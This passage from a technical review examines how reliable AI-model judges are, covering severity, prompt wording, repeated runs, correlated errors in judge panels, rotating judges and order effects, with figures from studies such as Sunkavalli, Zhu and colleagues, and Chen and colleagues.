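The coefficients may not transfer to research reports. They depend on how much the texts differ, and Sunkavalli chose the essays to cover the range of human scores, which affects the essay component. Reports by the best research agents may be much closer in quality than essays by a broad group of students. If the essay component were half as large and the errors stayed the same, the coefficients for three judges would be 0.79 and 0.68 instead of 0.88 and 0.81. The errors may also differ for a text of 10,000 words, and only a G study on such reports can measure them.

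### Fixed facets and higher coefficients

All the coefficients above treat judges as random. If the scores only have to hold for one named judge, its tendency to score particular essays higher or lower becomes part of what the study measures, so the 3,471 moves from the error to the numerator. The judge's severity no longer adds error either, because the same judge scores every essay. Only the noise between runs still counts as error, and the reliability for one run becomes (13,716 + 3,471)/(13,716 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.90, whether the scores are used to rank essays or to compare them with a fixed standard.

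The same scores thus have an absolute reliability of 0.59 or 0.90, depending on the claim they are used to support. The higher figure estimates how consistent this judge's scores would be if it ran again, and the lower figure estimates how well they would agree with another competent judge's. Sunkavalli calculated the first kind of reliability for each judge separately, and nine of the 12 reached at least 0.80 with a single run.

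Tasks can raise a coefficient in the same way. In the study by Song and colleagues, each student wrote two stories and two emails. Agreement studies often correlate two raters' scores on a single task, which treats the task as fixed. For the models' scores on stories, the components that affect the ranking of students were:

- student: 0.345
- student × task: 0.130
- student × rater: 0.094
- student × task × rater, including noise: 0.311

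The variance components add up to 0.880. If tasks are treated as fixed, the student × task component counts as real differences between students, so the coefficient for one rater and one task is (0.345 + 0.130)/0.880 = 0.540. If tasks are treated as random, that component counts as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.345/0.880 = 0.392.

| Raters and type of task | Tasks fixed | Tasks random |
|---|---|---|
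| Human raters, stories | 0.750 | 0.566 |
| Human raters, emails | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| Models, stories | 0.540 | 0.392 |
| Models, emails | 0.651 | 0.289 |

For both human and model raters, the email scores look more reliable than the story scores when tasks are treated as fixed, but less reliable when tasks are treated as random. This happens because students' relative performance changed more between the two emails than between the two stories, and treating tasks as fixed counts that change as skill. A team that chose a task type by the correlation between raters would have picked emails, which reveal less about students' general writing ability.

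Averaging over more tasks and raters reduces these errors. With two tasks of each type and two raters, Song and colleagues predict a coefficient of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models. The models differed less in severity than the two people did, but severity doesn't affect rankings. The models' coefficient was lower mainly because of error from the combination of student, task and rater. On stories, this component was 0.311 for the models and 0.068 for the human raters.

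The size of the gap is uncertain. It was estimated from 30 students and two human raters, and the models, which range from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, are several generations old. The 0.71 is therefore weak evidence about current judges. The effect of fixing the tasks is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the age of the models.

Song and colleagues also found that adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model made the average scores for emails less reliable. Every rater had the same weight, so the second model raised the models' share of the average from half to two thirds. The formulas for Sunkavalli's essays can't predict such a loss, because they assume that all judges come from the same population. A panel that mixes strong and weak judges should be analyzed by type of judge, and the weaker ones may deserve less weight.

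### The average score of a system

When a benchmark compares systems, it averages each system's scores over many tasks. *CyclicJudge* gives the error of this average for a system that writes one or more answers to every task. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, take as their target the average score that a full panel of judges would give. With n tasks, m answers per task, and K judges drawn from a panel of P, the variance of the system's average is:

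V(task)/n + V(answer)/(n × m) + V(residual)/(n × m × K) + (V(judge)/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The residual contains the noise between runs and the judges' opinions of particular answers. The final fraction, (P − K)/(P − 1), is 1 for a single judge and 0 for the whole panel. Adding tasks shrinks the first three terms but not the judge term, which does not contain n.

The data of Zhu and colleagues show how much this matters. Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and the same five models scored the answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2 the components were 0.634 for tasks, 0.076 for answers, 0.564 for the residual and 0.339 for judges. With one answer per question and one judge, the variance is:

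(0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80 + 0.339 = 0.016 + 0.339 = 0.355

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or 0.60 points. Using ten times as many questions would take 800 calls and lower it only to 0.58. Adding a second judge on the original 80 questions would take 160 calls and lower it to 0.37.

Confidence intervals that ignore the judge term become less trustworthy as the dataset grows. Messing simulated this with pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Three judges scored each pair under five instructions. A 95% interval from one judge and one instruction worked reasonably well with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, it contained the average across all judges and instructions only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result from that one judge and instruction.

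#### Differences between systems

When the same judge scores two systems, its overall severity cancels out of the difference between their scores, but a tendency to favor one system doesn't. In the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's, while Gemini 3 Flash scored its own 0.17 points higher than GPT-5.2's. Adding questions would make the estimate of each gap more precise but wouldn't settle which system is better.

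Anand's formula for the relative error of a system's average isolates this problem. With T tasks, J judges and R runs:

relative error = V(system × task)/T + V(system × judge)/J + V(system × task × judge)/(T × J) + V(run)/(T × J × R)

As T grows, every term shrinks toward zero except V(system × judge)/J. With one judge, reliability therefore can't exceed V(system)/(V(system) + V(system × judge)), however many tasks there are. Anand's limits of 0.600 and 0.798 for MT-Bench come from this formula.

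The relative error also determines the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect with 95% confidence:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

The 2 is there because both averages contain error. Anand estimated this difference on four sets of questions, and with one judge and 30 questions it was 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Unlimited questions would reduce it only to between 0.40 and 1.09 points. The median of 60 reported improvements that Anand collected from papers was 0.28 points. These estimates come from the full nine-judge panel, so a panel without its weak judge could detect smaller differences.

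Adding a second judge often improves reliability with less work than adding questions. On AlpacaEval 2, two judges with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.67. One judge needed 153 questions to match that, or 153 scorings per system instead of 60. The difference in work is larger for research reports, because each additional task also requires a new report from every system.

Changing the way judges score can help even more. When Anand replaced a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges to compare two answers directly, in both orders, raised the limit for a single judge to 0.986, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. The low limits therefore apply to scoring each answer separately, not to all model judging. All of this evidence comes from chat answers,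 so the same numbers may not hold for long reports.

#### Rotating the judges

A benchmark that can score each report only once can still use several judges. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the tasks and assign the judges in rotation, so that each judge scores the same number of answers from each system. This cancels out the judges' average differences in severity and takes no more calls than using a single judge. In a test with five calls per MT-Bench question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time. Rotating the judges over five answers reduced this to 20%, and having all five judges score one answer reduced it to 27%.

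The comparison between the last two figures counts only judge calls and leaves out the cost of producing the extra answers. A research report costs much more to produce than a chat answer, so a team with one report per task may do better to have all its judges score that report.

Examination boards can similarly gain from spreading texts over more raters. In the invented writing example, relative reliability is 0.74 when the same two raters score all three tasks. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module first published in 1992, calculates that it rises to 0.76 if each task has its own two raters, because each person's average then depends on six raters instead of two.

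Rotation makes the scores unsuitable for ranking individual reports or deciding which ones pass, because a report assigned to a severe judge gets a lower score than it would have received from a lenient one.

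## How much scores depend on the judge model, its instructions and repeated runs

Changing the judge model usually affects scores most, and rerunning the same judge usually affects them least. Rewording the instructions has little effect on average, but the same rewording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. This evidence comes from student essays, chat answers, summaries and safety tests. No study seems to have varied judges, instructions and runs together on long research reports, so the effects may be larger or smaller there. The closest is Hardy and Kim's study of lesson transcripts.

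### The judge model

On the 0–1,000 scale of the Brazilian essays, the most lenient of Sunkavalli's 12 judges averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The judges' correlations with the human scores hardly differed, and all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Four of the judges illustrate this:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
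|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, although their average scores are 149 points apart. Correlation doesn't reflect this gap because its formula subtracts each rater's own average, as with the severe judge in the earlier example. A team that chose the judge with the highest correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 147 points below the human reference.

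The human scores are an uncertain reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays. If the websites are lenient, the judges are less severe than they look, but the 219-point spread between the judges stays the same. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the average scores of 11 model judges spanned 15–33% of it.

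#### Estimating severity with a Rasch model

Examination researchers often estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model. Human raters rarely all read the same essays, so the model estimates severity and essay quality together. In Sunkavalli's version, the log odds that a judge gives score k instead of the next lower score are:

log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − run effect − step difficulty

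The competencies are the five aspects of writing that each judge scored. The step difficulty reflects how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to k. The human scores have a severity of zero by definition. All the terms are in logits, the unit of log odds. Each extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

The 12 judges spanned 2.72 logits in severity, or a factor of about 15 in the odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores. If the most lenient judge were equally likely to give an essay either score, the most severe judge would choose the higher of the two only about 6% of the time.

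When every judge scores every text, simple averages are enough to compare the judges' severity. In Sunkavalli's data, they ranked the judges in the same order as the Rasch model did. The model also assumes that a judge's five scores for an essay are independent after accounting for the model's terms, but the scores were much too similar to each other for that assumption to hold. Sunkavalli therefore reports severity mainly in points. A Rasch model is more useful when each judge scores only some of the reports.

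#### Severity can depend on the text

An average difference can hide large variation. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. An essay is often in the top fifth because its human score happened to be too high, so any second score will tend to be lower.

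Sunkavalli removed this artifact on the English essays by sorting them on one human rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. All 11 judges still squeezed the scores together on two of the four essay sets. The pattern was absent on a third set and reversed on a set of long narratives. A team therefore can't assume that a judge is equally severe on good and bad reports, or that its severity on one kind of text carries over to another.

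#### Severity and the choice of judge

Weighted kappa, unlike correlation, falls when a judge is too severe, so correcting for severity could change which judge agrees best with people. Sunkavalli tested this by estimating each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracting it from the scores on the other half, and ranking the judges by kappa before and after the correction.

Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029. Randomly shuffled corrections often produced larger reversals, and only a reversal above 0.107 would have been significant. The result is therefore no evidence that severity changes the ranking of judges. It is also weak evidence that severity doesn't, because the 12 judges' kappas ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38, and the significance threshold is more than half of that range.

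### The wording of the instructions

On AILuminate, the safety benchmark mentioned earlier, Messing had three judges rate 141 answers under five wordings. The largest sources of variance in the benchmark's average score were:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge × item | 16.7% |
| Judge × wording | 12.4% |
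| Wording alone | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve the judge add up to 73%. Dropping any one of the three judges left this total between 68% and 83%, so the result doesn't depend on a single unusual model.

These percentages describe an average over many items, while the shares for Sunkavalli's essays describe a single score. Averaging reduces the variance from differences between texts but not the variance from the judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's data, severity accounts for 16.7% of the variance in a single score. If one judge scored 100 essays on the same task, severity would account for about 90% of the variance in their average. Shares from two studies can therefore be meaningfully compared only if both describe the same kind of score.

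Wording can change scores even though its own share is tiny, because it can affect judges differently. If a new wording makes one judge 5 points stricter and another 5 points more lenient, its average effect is zero, but anyone who uses just one of the judges gets scores that shift by 5 points. Effects like this make up the 12.4% for judge × wording.

Sunkavalli's paraphrased rubrics had a similar effect. The rank correlations given earlier, 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English, are values of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The 11 judges form 55 pairs, so about 3 pairs swapped in Portuguese and 12 in English.

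Language may not explain the difference. On the English essay set for which Sunkavalli reports scores with a paraphrased rubric, nine of the 11 judges had average severities within 7% of the score range, so small shifts could easily change their order. The overall spread was more stable, at 33% of the range with the original rubric and 26% with the paraphrased one.

Larger changes to the instructions have larger effects. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became more severe and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. An estimate of a judge's severity therefore applies only to the rubric used to measure it.

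#### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Even trivial edits to a judge's instructions can affect its scores. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges four versions of each instruction: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (no longer current models), scored summaries, chat responses and images.

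Choi and colleagues analyzed the scores with a graded response model from item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. The model treats each wording like an exam question, with its own difficulty and ability to separate good texts from bad ones. It assumes that a text's underlying quality is the same under every wording.

They then set two standards. Texts with the same score should vary in estimated quality by about the same amount under every wording, and Choi and colleagues accept a variation of up to 10% between wordings. The other standard is a marginal reliability of at least 0.7:

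marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on six of the 14 text criteria. Detailed instructions often helped. With them, GPT-4o's variation between wordings fell from 28% to 10% on the naturalness of chat responses, and to 1% when the instructions also asked for step-by-step reasoning. But asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's variation on the same criterion from 21% to 47%, so teams need to test such a change on their own judge.

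The 0.7 threshold is harder to defend. Choi and colleagues take a reliability coefficient below 0.7 as a sign that the model is fundamentally incapable of judging. Zhu objects that this coefficient, like others of its kind, also depends on how much the texts differ, so the same judge can meet the threshold on varied texts but miss it on similar ones.

The rating scale also affects reliability. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale, so whether it passed depended on the scale. High reliability can also be misleading. All seven judges exceeded 0.7 on every image criterion, but their image scores barely correlated with human scores.

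### Repeated runs

Setting a model judge's temperature to 0 is an easy way to make its scores repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the judge's uncertainty about which score to give. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives a 52% probability to a score of 7 and 48% to a score of 8. At a higher temperature it would sometimes return 7 and sometimes 8, while at temperature 0 it would return 7 every time.

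Sunkavalli ran the main study at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated part of it at temperature 0. Depending on the judge, the higher temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variance between runs. At temperature 0, the cheaper judges had a reliability of 0.90–1.00 across their own reruns, and one gave identical scores every time. No judge's average severity changed by more than 9 points. Lowering the temperature to 0 can therefore make a judge almost perfectly repeatable, but a judge that was 189 points too severe will still be about that severe.

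Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always remove the variation between runs. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and its scores still varied. They also had three judge models score the same German summaries, answers and lists of topics on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between judges was 0.10–0.22, two to four times the standard deviation between runs of one judge.

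Severity explained only part of this disagreement, because the judges also ranked the texts differently. Their rank correlations averaged between 0.43 and 0.68, depending on which quality they scored. In the largest disagreements about whether answers were faithful to their sources, Dalerci and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini rejected an answer unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 accepted reasonable inferences. Running either model again wouldn't show which interpretation of the rubric is right.

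The length of the text may matter too. When the judges scored factual correctness, their rank correlation was 0.68 for answers to questions but 0.54 for summaries. Dalerci and colleagues attribute the difference to the answers being shorter, more constrained and therefore easier to check. If they are right, judges may disagree even more about research reports.

#### What reruns miss on long reports

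In *ViDR*, Shi, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 three times as a judge on a sample of long reports that combine text and figures. It scored each report on five dimensions, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. On every dimension, the three scores were within half a point of each other for more than 95% of the reports. Shi and colleagues reasonably conclude that random instability in the judge doesn't explain their main results.

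However, they didn't test a second judge or another wording of the instructions. The best system in their comparison used GPT-5.2, the same model as the judge, to write its reports and scored 3.94, while a version that used Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.74. The first version may really be better, or GPT-5.2 may give higher scores to its own writing. Rerunning GPT-5.2 as the judge can't show which explanation is right, but using a judge from another company could help.

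Shi and colleagues asked three people to review the judge's scores, and the reviewers considered 93% of them at least partly reasonable. But the reviewers saw each score with the judge's explanation, and accepting a score that has a plausible explanation is easier than arriving at the same score independently.

Messing found that several benchmarks for AI agents publish confidence intervals based only on reruns, and recommended treating such intervals as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the published intervals separated four of the 16 neighboring pairs of models. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the agents, the intervals no longer separated any of the pairs.

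A few repeated calls will reveal a very noisy judge, such as the two small models in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but consistent scores across those calls don't show how much another judge would disagree.

### Panels of judges and shared errors

Averaging over several judges reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

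effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is the correlation between judges' errors, ten judges count as ten independent judges when r = 0, but as only one when r = 1, because they all make the same mistakes. For any r above zero, the effective number of judges can't exceed 1/r, however large the panel is.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine judge models from seven families. The judges decided whether one short sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and any disagreement with the majority of 100 people counted as an error. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, calculated as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this number only to about 2.6.

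The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous items, but differences in item difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in any of Kohli's datasets.

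A similar study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), covers ten open-weight judges that compared pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.206, so the ten judges together gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran single judges several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority vote. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The formula gives the following values for their error correlations:

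| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five runs of one MiniMax judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Five runs of one Qwen3 judge (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

The numbers above are consistent with the relative reliability of 0.96 that the D study of Sunkavalli's essays predicted for ten judges. That figure measures agreement with another ten judges, which may make the same mistakes.

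Judges can also share a tendency to score too severely. All 11 judges scored Sunkavalli's English essays lower on average than the trained raters did. Averaging the judges' scores would remove the differences between them, but the result would still be below the human scores by about 19% of the score range. Hardy and Kim found a more serious shared error with lesson transcripts, where combining several models' ratings made them a worse guide to how much students learned.

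Averaging can still remove errors that the judges don't share. Messing tested it on 4,676 pairs of chat answers for which people had chosen the better one. Scores from one judge under one wording matched 67.0% of the human choices, and the average over three judges and five wordings matched 72.5%. When the judges compared the two answers directly, averaging raised agreement less, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

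#### Getting the benefit of a panel with fewer calls

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating five judges through the 80 MT-Bench questions, so that each judge grades 16 and grading a system takes 80 calls instead of the full panel's 400.

For GPT-5.2's answers, rotating the judges removes the variance due to the choice of judge, which lowers the standard error from 0.60 points with a single judge to 0.13 without extra calls. Having all five judges score every answer would lower it to 0.10.

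Assigning judges at random is less effective than rotating them, because some judges may happen to score more answers than others. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated tests with five calls per question, the winner differed from the full panel's choice 33% of the time with random assignment and 20% of the time with rotation.

Both figures are calculated as if the full panel's ranking were correct. Rotation gives a cheap estimate of the panel's average score, but that average includes any error that all five judges share.

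The benefit of using several judges also depends on how much they disagree about the ranking. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health conversations, four of the five judges ranked the systems in the same order. A single judge disagreed with the panel about the winner in 20% of tests, while every method that used several judges always agreed with the panel. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's more specific rubric may leave judges less room to favor their own style.

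## How order and position change scores

A judge's scores can also depend on the order of the material it receives. Rerunning the judge or adding more judges will not reveal this if every call uses the same order. Several such effects are possible, and each needs its own test. A judge may favor whichever of two reports comes first, or whichever score description comes last in the rubric. Its score for readability may depend on whether it has just scored coverage, and a flaw on the first page may lower a report's score more than the same flaw near the end.

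### The order of two reports

To test whether report order affects a judge's verdict, researchers run every comparison twice and swap the reports the second time. They should then record which report won, not which position, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) does in all its analyses of order. A judge that picks the first position both times has chosen a different report each time, so its two verdicts contradict each other.

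Chen and colleagues ran this test on pairs of creative texts, which averaged about 3,500 tokens, and pairs of medical reviews, which averaged about 4,800. The judges contradicted themselves on these shares of the pairs:

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% |
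| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on about half of the pairs, so noise alone can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% contradiction rate. It must often have chosen by position. GPT-5.2's 55.6% is harder to interpret because, with only about 90 pairs of medical reviews, a random judge could easily reach that rate.

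The direction of a judge's contradictions helps separate noise from a position preference. If the contradictions were pure noise, the judge would pick the first position in both orders about as often as the second. On short news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders 794 times and the first only once. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's estimated position effect on these summaries was close to zero, but it contradicted itself on 62% of the creative texts, so a test on short texts is weak evidence about long ones.

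An average can also hide contradictions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, this gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. But a judge can score near zero and still reverse many verdicts when the answers swap places, as long as the reversals go equally in both directions, so it is worth publishing both the share of contradictory pairs and their direction.

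Order has little effect on the accuracy of larger models and models that reason before answering in a related task, answering a question from a set of documents. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the document containing the answer among 19 others, and GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by at most 2.7 points with that document's position. This result may not carry over to comparing long texts, because the questions have a correct answer, while two long texts may be about equally good. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on roughly half of Chen and colleagues' pairs, and reasoning made Qwen3-32B less consistent on the medical reviews.

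Studies differ on whether swapping the order of two texts reverses a judge's verdict mainly when the pair is close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this pattern when judges chose which of two texts students would find easier. *FiRE* (2026), a study of judges that compare translations, found no systematic link between reversals and difficulty. Its judges reversed more than 30% of their English-to-Chinese verdicts on each of three dimensions, so an order test should cover every dimension, not just the overall verdict.

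The test should also extract verdicts the same way the real evaluation will. One way to save compute is to read the verdict only from the probabilities for the first token of the judge's answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge would not have opened with a verdict. Swapping the texts reversed 89.7% of the verdicts read from first-token probabilities, but only 47.5% when the judge wrote its full answer.

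### The order of the score descriptions

A judge that scores one report at a time can still be sensitive to order, because choosing a score from a rubric that describes each one is like answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this with six open-weight judges. Their four datasets contained chat answers, short stories and news summaries, all much shorter than research reports.

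They rotated the five score descriptions. The first order was 1-2-3-4-5, the next 2-3-4-5-1, and so on, followed by five rotations of the reversed list. Over the ten orders, each score appears exactly twice in each place. If a judge always gives a text a 4, its choice lands in each place 20% of the time. A departure from 20% therefore reveals a preference for a place in the list, whatever scores the texts deserve. On the news summaries, the judges chose the first and last places this often:

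| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favors the score description listed first in the rubric, and Gemma-3-27B favors the last, on all four datasets. With the usual list from 1 to 5, this would push GPT-OSS-20B toward low scores and Gemma-3-27B toward high ones. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened the preference by about a third.

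Xu and colleagues then chose the best of four texts in two ways, by averaging ten scores from the rotated lists and by averaging ten scores from the usual list. The two methods picked different winners in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no overall preference for any position, the winners differed in 21–38% of cases. Ties may account for some of these differences. At temperature 0, ten runs with the usual list almost always return the same whole number, so several texts can share the top score, while averaging over different lists produces fractions that break the tie.

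Averaging scores over ten orders raised the correlation with human scores for some judges, and about three orders gave two-thirds of that gain. Ten runs with the usual order gave only 8% of it. Random orders worked about as well as exact rotation, so a team can shuffle the descriptions for each of three runs. Checklists may need shuffling too. For five of the six judges, the preference for certain positions was weakest on scales with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

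### The order of the dimensions

A rubric that gives only a range, such as 0 to 10, has no score descriptions to shuffle, but a judge that scores several dimensions in one call still scores them in some order. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of the six dimensions in the story dataset and the four in the summary dataset, then tested whether each dimension's average score depended on its position. It did in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and dimension.

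The effects were large for a change that doesn't alter the text. The average score differed by 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale between a dimension's best and worst positions, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest difference for a single dimension was 0.80 points, a fifth of the scale's range, and came from Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries. The same judge scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its own average when engagement came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

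One possible cause is that a judge's earlier scores influence its later ones, as *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reported for summaries. Rotation is a poor test of this explanation because it keeps the same dimensions next to each other. A Williams square, a design from classical statistics, also varies the neighbors. For the four dimensions of DeepResearch Bench it could look like this:

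| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Readability | Instruction following |
| Order 2 | Insight | Instruction following | Comprehensiveness | Readability |
| Order 3 | Instruction following | Readability | Insight | Comprehensiveness |
| Order 4 | Readability | Comprehensiveness | Instruction following | Insight |

In a balanced Latin square, each dimension appears once in every position and once directly after every other dimension. But if insight comes second only when it follows comprehensiveness, the effect of its position can't be separated from the effect of the dimension before it. Researchers can separate the two by randomly reassigning the dimensions to the square for each batch of calls. Scoring each dimension in a separate call avoids the problem but costs more.

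### Where a flaw appears in the report

Testing whether a flaw's position in a report changes the score requires several copies of the report, with the same flaw inserted early, in the middle or late. Each copy also needs a control with a harmless sentence in the same spot, because any inserted sentence may interrupt the text. The flaw's effect is the control's score minus the flawed copy's score, and the test compares this effect across positions.

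Huang, He and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *Long-form RewardBench*. They generated texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each, inserting a false fact or a harmful passage in one and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same point in the other. The insertion point varied across the 7,200 pairs. GPT-4o recognized the better copy less often when the error was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end, and its accuracy generally fell as the texts grew longer. A small reward model, which outputs a number instead of a written judgment, was most accurate when the error was near the end, and length affected its accuracy less. These results cover only two models, and GPT-4o is several generations old.

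Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, tested newer models but on much shorter texts. They changed one sentence in Wikipedia extracts of up to 19 sentences, for example by inserting "not", and asked seven models to score the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. GPT-4o deducted up to 5.3 points more for a change in the first half than for one in the second, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points more. For the other five models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, the difference was about one point at most. Gemma 4's difference fell from 6.0 points to 0.9 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of score ranges from the instruction, so the effect depends on both the model and the instruction. Scoring similarity also differs from scoring quality, because the judge has the original text for comparison.

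Neither experiment used real research reports. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) did, planting one flaw at a time and recording its location. Two annotators checked that the flaw was present and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Sorting the results by location would show whether a flaw's position affects scores, but the judges' low sensitivity would make this difficult. When they scored whole reports separately, even the best judge scored the original above the flawed copy in only 47.5% of 200 cases. Judging smaller chunks raised GPT-5.4's rate from 38.0% to 55.3%. If a judge misses most flaws, a position test needs many reports or more obvious flaws.

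To test whether an error's position changes the score, a team could start with 40 reports and choose one self-contained error for each, such as a wrong figure. Each report would need a flawed copy and a control for each of three error positions, for a total of 240 texts per judge. The error has to make equal sense in all three positions, which rules out most flaws in reasoning.

### When to balance and when to estimate

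If order has nothing to do with quality, researchers should balance it by using each order equally often and averaging the scores. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) proposed scoring each text in both positions. For two reports, this doubles the number of calls. Wu and colleagues also gave the judge the same extracted passages in both orders, so that only the order changed.

Estimating the order effect in a pilot is still worthwhile, especially if the final evaluation can run only one order. The pilot should include repeated runs in the same order, because some verdicts change on a rerun even without a swap. Only the additional reversals after a swap are due to order. A constant preference for one position may be harmless for some uses. For example, if a judge scores every report next to a reference and the report always comes first, a preference for the first position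 raises all the reports' scores but hardly changes their ranking.

Balancing isn't always enough when a judge gives verdicts on several texts in one call. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three small models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection but 66.6% of those right after an acceptance, and the other two models showed a similar pattern. Li and Ding describe the verdicts with this model:

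log odds of acceptance = quality + effect of earlier verdicts + effect of coming first + batch effect

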